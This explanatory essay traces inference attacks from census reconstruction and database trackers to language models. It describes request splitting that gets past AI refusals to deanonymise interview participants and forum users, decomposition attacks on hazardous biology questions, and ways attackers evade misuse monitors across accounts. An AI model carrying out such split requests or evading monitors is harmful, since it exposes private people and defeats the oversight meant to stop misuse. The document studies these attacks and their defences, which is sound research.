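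The alternatives had drawbacks too. Swapping half the households made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did and still left the most exposed people easy to identify. Withholding risky figures, as the Bureau did in 1980, would have removed up to 87.7% of the block tables used for redistricting. Even that would not have fully protected people, because a reader can often recover a missing figure by subtracting the others from a published total, as with the salaries. To prevent this, an agency has to withhold some harmless figures too.

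The Bureau may now have to return to such methods. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned it from adding noise to any new statistical product. The order's preferred method is "coarsening", which means publishing less detail by rounding or using broader groups. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, and was a response to concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The published 2020 data will not change.

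In *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the Population Association of America and four other organisations of data users predict that the Commerce Department's data privacy directive will result in less privacy, less usable data, or both. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that key statistics for redistricting and policymaking could disappear. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the directive moves the Census Bureau closer to its 1980 standards, which the Bureau had found insufficient in its own simulated attacks.

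Coarsening the tables can prevent reconstruction if it removes enough detail, since it makes the answers fewer and less precise. But the 2010 block tables already grouped most adults into age bands several years wide, and the researchers could still reconstruct the records of 97 million people with certainty. To protect the same people without adding noise, the Bureau would have to publish much less about small areas than it did in 2010.

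## What happened when databases refused dangerous questions?

A statistical agency that publishes fixed tables can check all of them before release. By the 1970s, hospitals and employers had databases that let users ask their own questions, so a program had to decide on the spot which ones to answer. It could, for instance, give doctors a patient's full record but give administrators only counts and totals, and refuse any question whose answer would expose someone. Denning and Schlorer recall in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983) that nearly every safeguard researchers studied before the late 1970s was easy to get around, withheld too much, or took too much computing.

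### Refusing groups that are too small or too large

The simplest safeguard is to refuse questions that cover too few people. Suppose a company has ten employees, and its payroll database gives total salaries but refuses any question about fewer than three people. A total for one person would reveal that person's salary, and a total for two would let anyone who knows one of the salaries subtract it to find the other.

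A minimum size isn't enough, because a user can find one person's value by subtracting the total for the other nine employees from the total for all ten. The database also has to refuse questions about very large groups. With *n* people and a minimum of *k*, it answers only questions about groups of *k* to *n* − *k* people, which here means three to seven.

Now suppose one department has six people, five of them men. The six earn £300,000 in total and the five men earn £240,000. Both groups are within the limits, so the database gives both totals, and the difference of £60,000 is the salary of the department's only woman.

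Counts can expose her in the same way. To find out whether she has a company loan, a user can ask how many people in the department are men or have a loan. If the answer is six, she has one, and if it's five, she doesn't.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), call a description such as "men in that department" a tracker, because it helps the user track down facts about someone the database won't answer direct questions about. Jan Schlorer had already described this kind of tracker, which works for one target at a time and requires the user to know enough to single that person out. If the department had two women, the subtraction would give only their combined salary.

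Denning and her co-authors found a more powerful version, the general tracker, which works for everyone in the database. It is any description *T* that fits between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people. Suppose the database refuses a question about a group *C* because *C* is too small. The user can still get its total from

total(*C*) = total(*C* or *T*) + total(*C* or not *T*) − total(everyone).

This works because the first two totals on the right together count each member of *C* twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for *C*. The database also refuses to give the total for everyone, but the user can get it by adding the totals for *T* and not *T*, which are both allowed.

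Their example is a college with 12 staff and students, where the database refuses groups smaller than two or larger than ten. The target is Dodd, the only woman who is a professor of computer science, and the tracker is "male". The seven men earn 104 thousand dollars and the five women earn 90 thousand, so everyone together earns 194 thousand. The men plus Dodd earn 119 thousand. The women plus Dodd still earn 90 thousand, since she is already one of them. Adding 119 and 90 and subtracting 194 gives her salary, 15 thousand dollars. (A user who knew that Dodd was a woman could simply subtract 104 from 119, but the longer sum also works for a group that includes both men and women.)

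A general tracker takes two questions to set up and at most four more for each refused question, so a user could look up a hundred people with about 400 questions. It exists only if *k* is at most a quarter of *n*, so it can't work at the company with ten employees and a minimum of three. Denning and colleagues also describe a double tracker, which uses a pair of overlapping descriptions. It can work when *k* is as much as a third of *n*, so it could work at that company, and it lets a user answer any refused question with at most seven permitted ones.

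Trackers are easy to find. If a database has at least 4*k* people and they fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable types, it must have a general tracker. A database with too little variety to have one probably isn't much use to researchers. Individual trackers take a little more searching. Schlorer found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. Someone who knew ten characteristics of a patient could find a tracker, if one existed, by trying at most 1,024 combinations.

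Raising the minimum group size doesn't solve the problem. Individual trackers usually exist even when the database answers only questions about close to half the people in it, a restriction that makes it nearly useless for honest research. Denning and colleagues conclude that no database can give exact statistics about any group a user chooses and also keep every record secret. They suggest adding noise or answering from random samples, an approach that later led to differential privacy.

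### Remembering earlier answers

The size rule fails because it judges each question separately. Splitting a request gets past a language model's refusals in much the same way. In *Secure Databases* (1979), Dobkin, Jones and Lipton similarly criticized the access controls of their day for having "no notion of a history of information already given out".

In query auditing, a program called the auditor sits between the users and the data. It checks each new question against earlier ones and refuses to answer if the answer would expose someone. At the company with ten employees, it would give the department's total of 300 thousand and then refuse to give the men's total. Denning and Schlorer credit Ivan Fellegi, a statistician who worked on protecting census records, with first suggesting the idea, though he didn't propose a practical way to do it.

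One crude method is to refuse any question about a group that shares too many members with an earlier group. This would also block a lot of ordinary work, since a department's total payroll and the payroll for its permanent staff cover mostly the same people. A better auditor checks whether the answers together would reveal anyone's exact value. For totals of numbers that could be anything, a computer can check this quickly by solving linear equations. With such an auditor, the four colleagues' employer would have released any three of their salary totals and refused the fourth.

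Auditing is harder when each value must be either yes or no. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* include an example, restated here with patients. A database reports that exactly one of Ana, Ben and Dev has a disease, exactly one of Ben and Carla has it, and exactly one of Ana and Carla has it. The last two counts mean that Ana and Ben are either both ill or both well. They can't both be ill, because the first count would then be at least two. So both are well, Carla and Dev are ill, and three harmless-looking answers have exposed all four people. If the values could be any number, the same three equations would have infinitely many solutions and would expose nobody.

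In *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2003), Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that auditing counts like these is coNP-complete. No program can do it quickly in every case unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP). In *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (2008), Jonsson and Krokhin extended the analysis to other kinds of question about values from a limited range. An auditor can efficiently check questions about the largest value in a group, or about the smallest, but checking a mixture of the two is hard in general, as is checking medians or averages.

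These results are less damaging than they sound, because they concern the worst cases. Abowd and colleagues in effect audited a very large database when they reconstructed the 2010 census, though the data's division into small blocks helped. An auditor could also refuse to answer whenever it ran out of time.

Another option is a quick test that errs on the side of refusing. Kleinberg and his co-authors found one for yes/no values, which Shmatikov summarises. For each person, the auditor looks for someone with the opposite value who has been in exactly the same groups. Swapping the two values wouldn't change any answer, so users can't tell which person has which. If everyone has such a partner, nobody is exposed. The test refuses some safe questions, but a more serious flaw is that the auditor uses the true values to decide whether to refuse.

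### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose three people have different salaries, and a database has revealed that the largest is 9. A user then asks for the larger of the first two salaries. If it is 9, the database answers, because the user can't tell which of the two people earns it. If it is less than 9, the database refuses, because the answer would reveal that the third person earns 9. But the user can follow the same reasoning, so the refusal also reveals the third person's salary.

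A user could repeat this across a whole database in groups of four. After learning the largest salary in a group, the user asks for the largest among three of its members and, if the auditor answers, for the largest among two of those three. Each of these two follow-up questions has a one in four chance of being the one that triggers a refusal and exposes the top earner, so the user would identify the top earner in about half the groups, or one person in eight overall.

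A single refusal can also expose several people. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, three values add up to 15 and the auditor refuses to give the largest. If the values weren't all equal, the largest would be more than 5, and the user wouldn't know whose it was. The answer would expose someone only if all three values were 5, so the refusal reveals all three.

In another of Nissim's examples, values range from 0 to 100, and the auditor must stop anyone from learning a value to within 1. It refuses the first question, which asks for the total of two people's values. The user concludes that both values must be close to 0 or both close to 100, because otherwise their total wouldn't reveal either one that precisely. The auditor then reveals that the second person's value and a third person's add up to 50. The second value therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are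 close to 0 and the third is close to 50. The auditor allowed the second question because it recorded its answers but not its refusals.

### Refusals that a user could predict

Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim identified this general problem in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005), and showed that an attacker could use some earlier auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database. Their remedy is to decide whether to refuse using only the earlier questions, the earlier answers and the new question, all of which the user already has. The user could then run the same procedure and predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the data.

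For the three salaries, a simulatable auditor checks every answer consistent with what the user has already learned. Some of those answers would expose the third person, so it refuses regardless of who earns 9. People who want to keep a secret often do the same by declining to comment on any rumour, true or false, because declining only when the rumour is true would confirm it.

The auditor also refuses many questions whose true answers would have been harmless. If each of the three people is equally likely to be the top earner, the true answer would have been safe two times out of three. In the example with a total of 15, a simulatable auditor always refuses to give the largest value because all three values could be equal, even though they rarely are.

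How many extra questions a simulatable auditor must refuse, because it decides without looking at the true answer, depends heavily on the kind of data. For totals of numbers that could be anything, it refuses no extra questions, because whether the totals expose someone depends only on who is in each group. For yes/no facts, a strict simulatable auditor must refuse every count. If a researcher asks how many of 200 employees have diabetes, the answer could be 200, which would expose everyone, and the same reasoning applies to any other group. An auditor that checks the true number first can answer, but then its refusals can reveal information again.

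Kenthapadi and his co-authors also proposed a looser standard that avoids some of this. It treats an answer as harmful if it greatly changes the odds that someone's value lies in a particular range, and it accepts a small risk that this will happen. The auditor can then ignore the remote possibility that all 200 employees have diabetes. But it needs assumptions about what users believe before they ask in order to calculate the odds. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a different auditor that handles a mixture of totals, largest values and smallest values without revealing anything through its refusals.

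### Outside knowledge and collusion

Such assumptions are often wrong, because users learn things from sources other than the database. Adam and Wortmann, in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (1989), say that assumptions about this outside knowledge are crucial to designing an effective safeguard. Suppose the auditor releases the total salary of a team of three. One member knows their own salary and can look up a colleague's on a published pay scale, so they can work out the third. The auditor counted three unknowns, but this user had only one. More computing power wouldn't correct the count, because the database has no record of what the user already knows.

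Changes to the data cause a similar problem. If a team's payroll rises from 300 to 355 thousand the week someone joins, and nothing else has changed, the newcomer earns 55 thousand. An auditor can account for this only if it also records who was on the team when it gave each earlier answer.

Users can collude to get past auditing even when none of them has outside knowledge. Adam and Wortmann describe auditors that keep a separate history for each user. One employee could ask for the department's total salary and another for the men's total, and neither history would look suspicious. The two could then subtract one total from the other to learn the salary of the department's only woman.

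A single history for all users would prevent this, but the database would soon run out of new totals it could safely release. Each total that users can't calculate from earlier ones gives them another independent equation, and *n* such equations are enough to work out all *n* salaries. A company with ten employees could therefore release at most nine of these totals across all users until the data changed. The first user might use up all nine on trivial questions, by accident or to stop others from using the database.

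Operators therefore have a strong reason to keep separate accounts, and some still do. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) studies services in which many accounts search the same collection of documents and a language model answers from the results. These services add noise instead of refusing, and each account has a differential privacy guarantee with its own ε. When *k* accounts work together, the leakage grows with the square root of *k*, so a hundred accounts can extract about ten times as much as the guarantee allows for one. Burnat proposes an audit that covers groups of colluding accounts up to a declared size, so the operator must still guess how many accounts one person might control.

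## Can a refused inference be assembled from permitted requests?

A model can refuse to name the person behind an account but still do every task needed to identify them. Request splitting means getting a refused result through several requests that each look harmless, much as a tracker recovered a refused salary from permitted totals. To re-identify someone, a user can separately ask the model to summarise what the person has written, search for people who fit a description, and rank the candidates. Recruiters and fraud investigators make such requests every day. The user learns the name only by combining the results.

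When developers discover a jailbreak, they can train the model to recognise the forbidden request inside it. Splitting a forbidden request into permitted ones is harder to train against because the model is supposed to answer each of them.

### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, conducted by a tool powered by Claude. Anthropic stated that the participants had consented. The 125 scientists among them each described a recent research project, from first idea to final output. Anthropic had redacted some of the details.

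Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the scientists had mentioned published work in their interviews, and matched six of those interviews to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li got past the models' safeguards by breaking the search into harmless-looking tasks, and had similar success with ordinary chat services that require no programming.

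Matching an interview to a publication doesn't always identify the speaker. A paper with five authors leaves five possibilities, but some of the six matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which has only one author. Li had no answer key and checked the matches by hand, comparing details such as methods, timelines and team make-up. The model was very confident about a seventh match, which Li rejected because the project described was probably still under review. The search had still found earlier papers by much the same group. Li expects more of the interviews to become identifiable as the scientists publish more of their work.

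Six matches are only about 5% of the 125 scientists, but an attacker can skip interviews that mention no publications. Being identified could also do serious harm, because some of the scientists had admitted doubts about their technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might not allow.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested at least hiding the dataset temporarily and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they preferred anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

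Unlike forum users, the participants consented to take part. But Anthropic's advice works only if people can tell which details identify them. A scientist could leave out their name, employer and city and still describe a method that appears in only one dissertation. Participants may also have expected more protection than they got. The script for the general workforce interviews, which Li quotes, included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic tells participants that it may publish their de-identified responses, in line with the choices they make during the session.

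### From pseudonymous accounts to names

Li studied a small number of unusually detailed transcripts. Lermen and colleagues studied people who post under pseudonyms. Nobody can check a guess about someone who is truly anonymous, so the researchers used people whose identities were known. They found users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum profiles, then tested whether a model could match the profiles to the LinkedIn pages.

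An agent with access to the web correctly identified 226 of 338 such users, for $1 to $4 each. Ninety percent of the names it gave were right, so it must have given about 25 wrong names and no name for the other 87 or so users.

Results on Reddit depended on what people wrote about. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics and named the wrong person for five. Among 36 people who discussed careers in software engineering, it identified nine and named the wrong person for one. Many of the engineers wrote about general topics without mentioning their employers or projects, which is probably why the agent often gave no answer.

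Lermen and colleagues also gave an agent 33 of the scientists' interviews without splitting the task. The agent named nine scientists correctly and two incorrectly, and in the other 22 cases it refused or found no convincing match. As in Li's experiment, the researchers had to verify the matches by hand. The agent's 27% success rate is close to Li's 25%, although Li counted matched publications rather than named people. Splitting the task therefore isn't always necessary. Agents refused in some of the tests, but small changes to the wording were enough to prevent this.

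For larger numbers of people, the researchers built a pipeline that summarises profiles, searches for similar ones and compares the best candidates in separate stages. It searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. The table shows recall, the percentage of people the pipeline matched correctly, when it gave only answers confident enough to reach a set level of precision.

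| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Search alone | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| Search, then comparison by a model that reasons at length | 54.2 | 45.1 |

At 99% precision, the full pipeline would match about 445 of the 987 people correctly and four or five wrongly. An attacker could act on a list that accurate without checking each name.

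The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% exaggerates what language models add, because the older method was designed for structured data such as film ratings and does badly with prose. The rise from 4.4% to 45.1% is more informative. It shows that most of the reliable matches depend on a capable model comparing the candidates, so a refusal at that stage would hurt the attacker most. Unfortunately, a company merging duplicate customer records also needs to know whether two descriptions fit the same person. (The researchers used commercial models for the comparison, so the results don't show how much accuracy an attacker would lose by switching to an open-weight one.)

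Having more candidate accounts made people only somewhat harder to identify. Recall at 90% precision fell by 13 percentage points as the number of accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000. Extrapolating this trend to a million accounts gives a rough estimate of 45% recall.

People who wrote less were better protected. In another test, the pipeline used only people's remarks about films to link their posts in Reddit's main film forum to their posts in smaller ones. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had discussed just one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more. In a third test, the researchers split long Reddit histories into halves separated by a year, and the pipeline matched about a third of them at 99% precision. Linking two accounts gives an attacker more material to search with.

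In that last test, the models refused to summarise the histories of 83 people out of thousands because of inappropriate content. Many of PaLM 2's refusals in 2023 were also reactions to the subjects people had written about.

### Would it work as well on people who are hiding?

Lermen and colleagues expect their tests to overestimate how often their method would succeed in the real world. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so even after direct identifiers are removed, their posts probably reveal more than those of people who are. Two halves of one account are also likely to be more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

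The main tests were easier in another way, because every person had a match among the candidates. A real attacker often won't know whether the target has an account on the site, and any search for someone who doesn't have one could name the wrong person. The researchers therefore recalculated the results for a simpler version of the pipeline, assuming that only one search in 10,000 had a match. It still found at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

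The models' training data may also have included some of the posts. Memorization can't explain everything, because more reasoning effort raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1% in the LinkedIn test, and a model that had only memorized the answer would have gained little from more reasoning.

Even a much lower success rate would be worrying at these prices. If the agent identified truly anonymous users only a tenth as often as it identified the Hacker News users, an attacker would pay at most about $60 for each correct name. Wrong names would probably be more common, so the attacker would have to spend more time checking names.

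The abstract listed for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, gives no accuracy figures and omits one of the three matching tests, the one with the year's gap. Lermen and colleagues still conclude there that the "practical obscurity" protecting pseudonymous users no longer holds.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that the companies providing the models can prevent this. They think refusals and monitoring can help, but point out that each stage of their pipeline looks like normal use. Neither safeguard applies to open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals and no company monitors what they do.

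### Splitting against models that refuse more

Splitting a question seems most useful against the models that are best at refusing. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote dangerous multiple-choice biology questions that were too hard for weak models and that well-guarded models would refuse. They compared jailbreaks with splitting, in which a weak model breaks the question into parts, asks a stronger model about them and combines the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly for two of the stronger models.

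| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best form of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

An attacker facing Gemini 2.5 Pro did not need to split a question into permitted requests. GPT-5 refused almost every direct question and resisted jailbreaks fairly well, but splitting got the right answer about half the time. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. Making a model better at resisting jailbreaks may therefore push determined attackers towards splitting.

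GPT-5's refusals still helped, since it answered only about 48% of the partial questions in one version of the attack. It might refuse fewer of them in a search for a person, because a request to summarise someone's posts about gardening sounds harmless, whereas a fragment of a dangerous biology question may still be recognisable as dangerous biology.

### Monitoring a conversation or an account

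If the harm appears only when the pieces are combined, a provider can try to monitor them together. A monitor is a separate program, usually another language model, that reads the traffic and flags misuse. The simplest approach is to monitor a whole conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 kinds of monitor on about 6,200 simulated transcripts, covering tasks split across requests and another kind of attack. A typical split task had seven parts.

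Monitors that judged the model's actions detected split requests with an AUC of 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful conversation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The monitors were much worse at timing their warnings. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as timely only if it came after the model's first harmful step and no later than the completion of the harmful task. All the monitors did poorly on this measure for split requests. Timing is especially important for privacy because a user who has learned a stranger's name can't be made to forget it. But a monitor that stepped in at the first summary of someone's posts would interrupt a lot of honest work. Pramod and colleagues also warn that benchmark results probably overestimate safety, since real attackers can be more inventive.

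A user can easily start a new conversation, so the next step is to monitor the account. In the 2025 study, Brown and colleagues first tested classifiers that judged each request separately. Llama Guard, a small open-weight model made for classifying requests, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76, so split requests were still harder to detect.

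The researchers then had the monitor keep each user's most suspicious requests and judge them together. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, but Llama 3 70B, a larger model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. More capable monitors are evidently better at detecting patterns across requests, and today's best models might do better still. But false alarms rose significantly when attackers hid their harmful requests among many ordinary ones. The method also assumes that the provider can trace every request to one user.

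### Monitoring across accounts

Attackers have already split attacks across sessions that look unrelated. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a hacking campaign against about thirty targets in which the attackers had Claude carry out small tasks that seemed innocent. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, but only after the attack was under way.

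The researchers built a monitor to do this in real time. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews its requests together. About 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay because the monitor seldom triggered this review.

In tests on simulated hacking campaigns hidden in harmless traffic, the new monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns when there were 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A standard monitor with the same rate of false alarms caught 55%. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87%, compared with 75% for the standard monitor. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

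The false alarms would be a problem for a large service. In the test with more harmless traffic, the monitor wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, which would be nearly 15,000 a day on a service with a million harmless conversations daily. Harmful conversations are also likely to be much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. Brown and colleagues conclude that their monitor helps catch distributed misuse but does not solve it.

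In their two-month test, six people tried to defeat the monitor. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same text across accounts. This is encouraging for privacy because bulk profiling involves a lot of similar repetition. Tömekçe and colleagues, for example, used the same reframing text for every photograph. A monitor that compares requests across accounts would have a better chance of noticing someone who profiles ten thousand people than of noticing a stalker who asks about one.

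The repetition might be less revealing if the attacker had split the task, since many companies have models summarise large numbers of posts for ordinary reasons, such as learning what customers think of a product. A search for one person could still leave traces if the same rare hobby and former employer kept appearing in requests from different accounts. None of these studies focuses on re-identification, so it's unclear how well a monitor would detect them.

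Linking also fails if the attacker uses accounts the provider cannot connect. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies in this setting and found that each either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. They therefore suggest other measures, such as reliable ways to link identities or a cost for creating new ones.

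Checking identities would make extra accounts harder to get, but it would require all users to give up some of their own anonymity to protect other people's. That includes people who want to check what a stranger could infer from a draft post. The provider would also have to keep a record of what its users ask, much of which is private.

Even perfect identity checks at one company wouldn't cover requests sent to another. If an attacker split the task among several companies, each would see only ordinary requests. The companies could detect more by pooling their records, but that would mean sharing their users' conversations with competitors. And if the attacker did one part of the task with an open-weight model on their own computer, no company would have a record of that part.

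## How much can any refusing model withhold and stay useful?

An attacker who splits a request into parts never needs a forbidden answer, so counting a model's forbidden answers is a poor way to measure how much information it reveals. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead measures what the attacker has learned from all the answers together.

They call this kind of attacker an inferential adversary. The attacker wants to know something, and succeeds to the extent that the model's answers make them more confident about it. Someone using a jailbreak wants a particular forbidden output and either gets it or doesn't. A model could resist every jailbreak and still do little to stop an inferential adversary. In an experiment with hazardous science questions, splitting the questions into parts extracted more information from a guarded model than a standard jailbreak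 did, and set off its filters less often.

### Measuring what an attacker learns

Glukhov and colleagues compare the probability that the attacker gives to the private fact before and after questioning the model:

leakage = *p*(after) × log[*p*(after) / *p*(before)].

Suppose an attacker starts out giving Melbourne a probability of 0.01 as the commuter's home city, and the model's answers raise it to 0.8. The leakage is 0.8 × log 80, or about 3.5 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

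Multiplying by the final probability keeps the measure low when a change leaves the attacker still knowing almost nothing. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the formula gives about 2 nats for the first and 0.02 for the second.

Leakage also depends heavily on the asker's starting point. The same answer leaks nothing to a neighbour who already put the probability at 0.8, and less than 0.4 nats to someone who could have reached 0.5 by hand.

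The measure counts harm only when the answers move the attacker towards the forbidden conclusion. If they wrongly convince the attacker that the commuter lives in Copenhagen, it records no harm. That makes sense for dangerous science, where a would-be poisoner with a wrong recipe is less of a threat. It fits privacy less well, since someone who is sure of the wrong name may go after the wrong person.

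The formula can also understate the importance of an early answer. Suppose the first answer reveals only that the commuter is in Australia, which raises the probability of Melbourne from 0.01 to 0.2. The second answer then raises it to 0.8. The first answer leaks 0.6 nats, and the second leaks 1.1 nats measured from 0.2. Together they leak 3.5 nats, about twice the sum. Leakages do add up on average if the average includes the answers that would have ruled Melbourne out, so the theory's limits apply to average leakage.

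### Adding up the answers

A provider would like to guarantee that 100 answers together leak no more than some small amount, whatever the attacker asks. Checking every possible set of 100 questions is hopeless, so Glukhov and colleagues work from a limit on each answer. If any one answer leaks at most *b* on average, then *k* answers leak at most

*kb* + *d*,

where *d* measures how much the answers depend on one another once the private fact is fixed. It is zero if the fact completely determines the answers, or if they are independent of one another given the fact.

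When that condition fails, harmless answers can combine into a harmful one. Suppose one answer links a pseudonymous account to a second account, and another places the second account's owner in Melbourne. Someone who knew nothing about either account couldn't tell from one answer alone where the first account's owner lives, but could from both together. Here *b* is close to zero and *d* accounts for nearly all the leakage. Many searches for a person involve linking texts and then profiling their author, so the condition seems likely to fail in some of the cases that matter most.

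The bound also takes the list of questions as fixed in advance, while a real attacker chooses each question in light of the last answer. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, allow for this and ask how many questions an attacker needs. To pick out one of *K* equally likely possibilities with an error rate of at most *δ*, the number is at least

[(1 − *δ*) log₂ *K* − 1] / *I*,

where *I* is the most that one answer can leak, in bits. If the commuter could live in any of 1,000 cities and each answer leaks at most a tenth of a bit, an attacker who accepts a 10% risk of error needs at least 80 questions. Halving the leakage doubles the number to 160. That is a nuisance for a person typing but hardly any trouble for a program.

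Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven models, using attacks such as extracting a developer's hidden instructions. When attackers adapted to the replies, the number of questions they needed was close to inversely proportional to the leakage. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand questions, while those who could also read its reasoning needed a few dozen. This is a reason to worry about refusals that explain the clues, as most of the refusals to locate photographs did.

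### Answering one question in 400

Glukhov and colleagues describe one safeguard that would meet such a limit. It is adapted from randomised response, a method for sensitive surveys. For each question, it randomly either passes on the model's answer or returns nothing. The chance of passing on the answer is the permitted leakage divided by the most that any answer could leak.

Suppose a provider wants to keep total leakage below 0.5 nats over 100 questions, and the most revealing answer could leak 2 nats. If the answers meet the independence condition, each can leak up to 0.005 nats on average. Dividing 0.005 by 2 gives 0.0025, so the model can answer about one question in 400.

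Even then, the guarantee is only an average. An attacker who asks 100 questions has a 22% chance of getting at least one answer, and that answer could leak the full 2 nats. With ten accounts and 1,000 questions, the chance rises to 92%, even though the provider's guarantee still holds for each account.

Honest users fare much worse. The safeguard can't distinguish them from attackers, so they also get an answer one time in 400. If a blank reply is useless to them, the model keeps 0.25% of its usefulness wherever the safeguard applies.

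A strict guarantee against inference would restrict a lot of ordinary general knowledge, even if the provider set the odds of answering separately for each question. Most questions to a chatbot have nothing to do with anyone's private life, but the model couldn't answer all of them freely, because the limit has to hold for every attacker, including ones who know things the provider doesn't. For example, the answer to "Where are hook turns common?" leaks nothing about the commuter to a tourist, but it could leak 3.5 nats to someone who has the commuter's comment. By the same arithmetic, the model could answer that question only about one time in 700.

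The safeguard does have one advantage over trained refusals. Its refusals reveal nothing because chance alone decides them, and the proof depends on this. A model that refuses because it has detected a revealing comment doesn't meet that assumption, even if the refusal is a single polite sentence.

### What an honest user can still learn

Randomised response is crude, so its cost doesn't show that every safeguard must be as costly. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for any safeguard that holds the leakage per answer to *b*. What an honest user learns from an answer, on average, can't exceed the sum of three quantities:

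- the permitted leakage *b*
- what the user would still not know after learning the answer to the harmful question
- what the answer would teach an attacker about permitted conclusions.

The limit applies for every harmful question, so the one that gives the smallest sum sets the ceiling.

Knowing where the commuter lives would hardly help a model translate the commuter's remark into French. For a user who wants that translation, the middle quantity is therefore large, and the theorem's ceiling is high enough to allow a full answer. A well-designed safeguard could in principle protect the commuter without making the translation less useful to this user.

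A forum moderator who needs to know whether a user is a child is in a different position, because a stalker may want to know exactly the same thing. Once the moderator has the answer to that question, there is nothing left to learn, so the middle quantity is zero. If every answer to the question counts as harmful, the last quantity is zero too, and the moderator can learn only *b*.

A moderator who thinks someone is equally likely to be a child or an adult would need 0.69 nats of information to be certain. With a limit of 0.005 nats per answer, the model could raise the moderator's confidence from 50% to about 55%, or give certainty to about one moderator in 140. Better training can't improve on this, because the theorem covers every safeguard that meets the limit and treats the two users alike. A provider can help the moderator more only by accepting more leakage or by finding out who is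 asking.

The trade-off between withholding information and being useful is severe only where honest and harmful users ask the same questions. Elsewhere, today's models could probably improve at one without getting worse at the other. *SNEAK* (2026) tests this with a game in which a model sends a message that should let an ally identify a secret without revealing it to an opponent. The messages that helped the ally most also tended to help the opponent, and no model consistently combined high usefulness with low leakage. People were also very useful to their allies but leaked substantially less, so the models had room to improve. But the game gives the ally and the opponent different information, which a clever message can exploit. There may be no such difference between a moderator and a stalker who paste in the same comments.

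### Can a filter judge meaning?

In an earlier paper, *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that safeguards face a different kind of limit, because judging outputs by their meaning can be undecidable, which means that no program can do it correctly in every case.

The argument concerns outputs that are themselves programs, and it rests on a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. Suppose a filter could always recognise programs that delete a user's files. If we add a last line that deletes everything to a program that otherwise deletes nothing, the new program deletes files only if the original finishes. We could therefore use the filter to find out whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case, so no such filter can exist. The same reasoning applies to almost any other behaviour a filter might look for.

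The theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice because outputs have a maximum length and computers have limited memory, a limitation acknowledged in the 2023 paper. According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a model that can produce any text of any length has a perfect filter only if some program can decide whether a text breaks the rules. Limiting the length makes the number of possible outputs finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous list.

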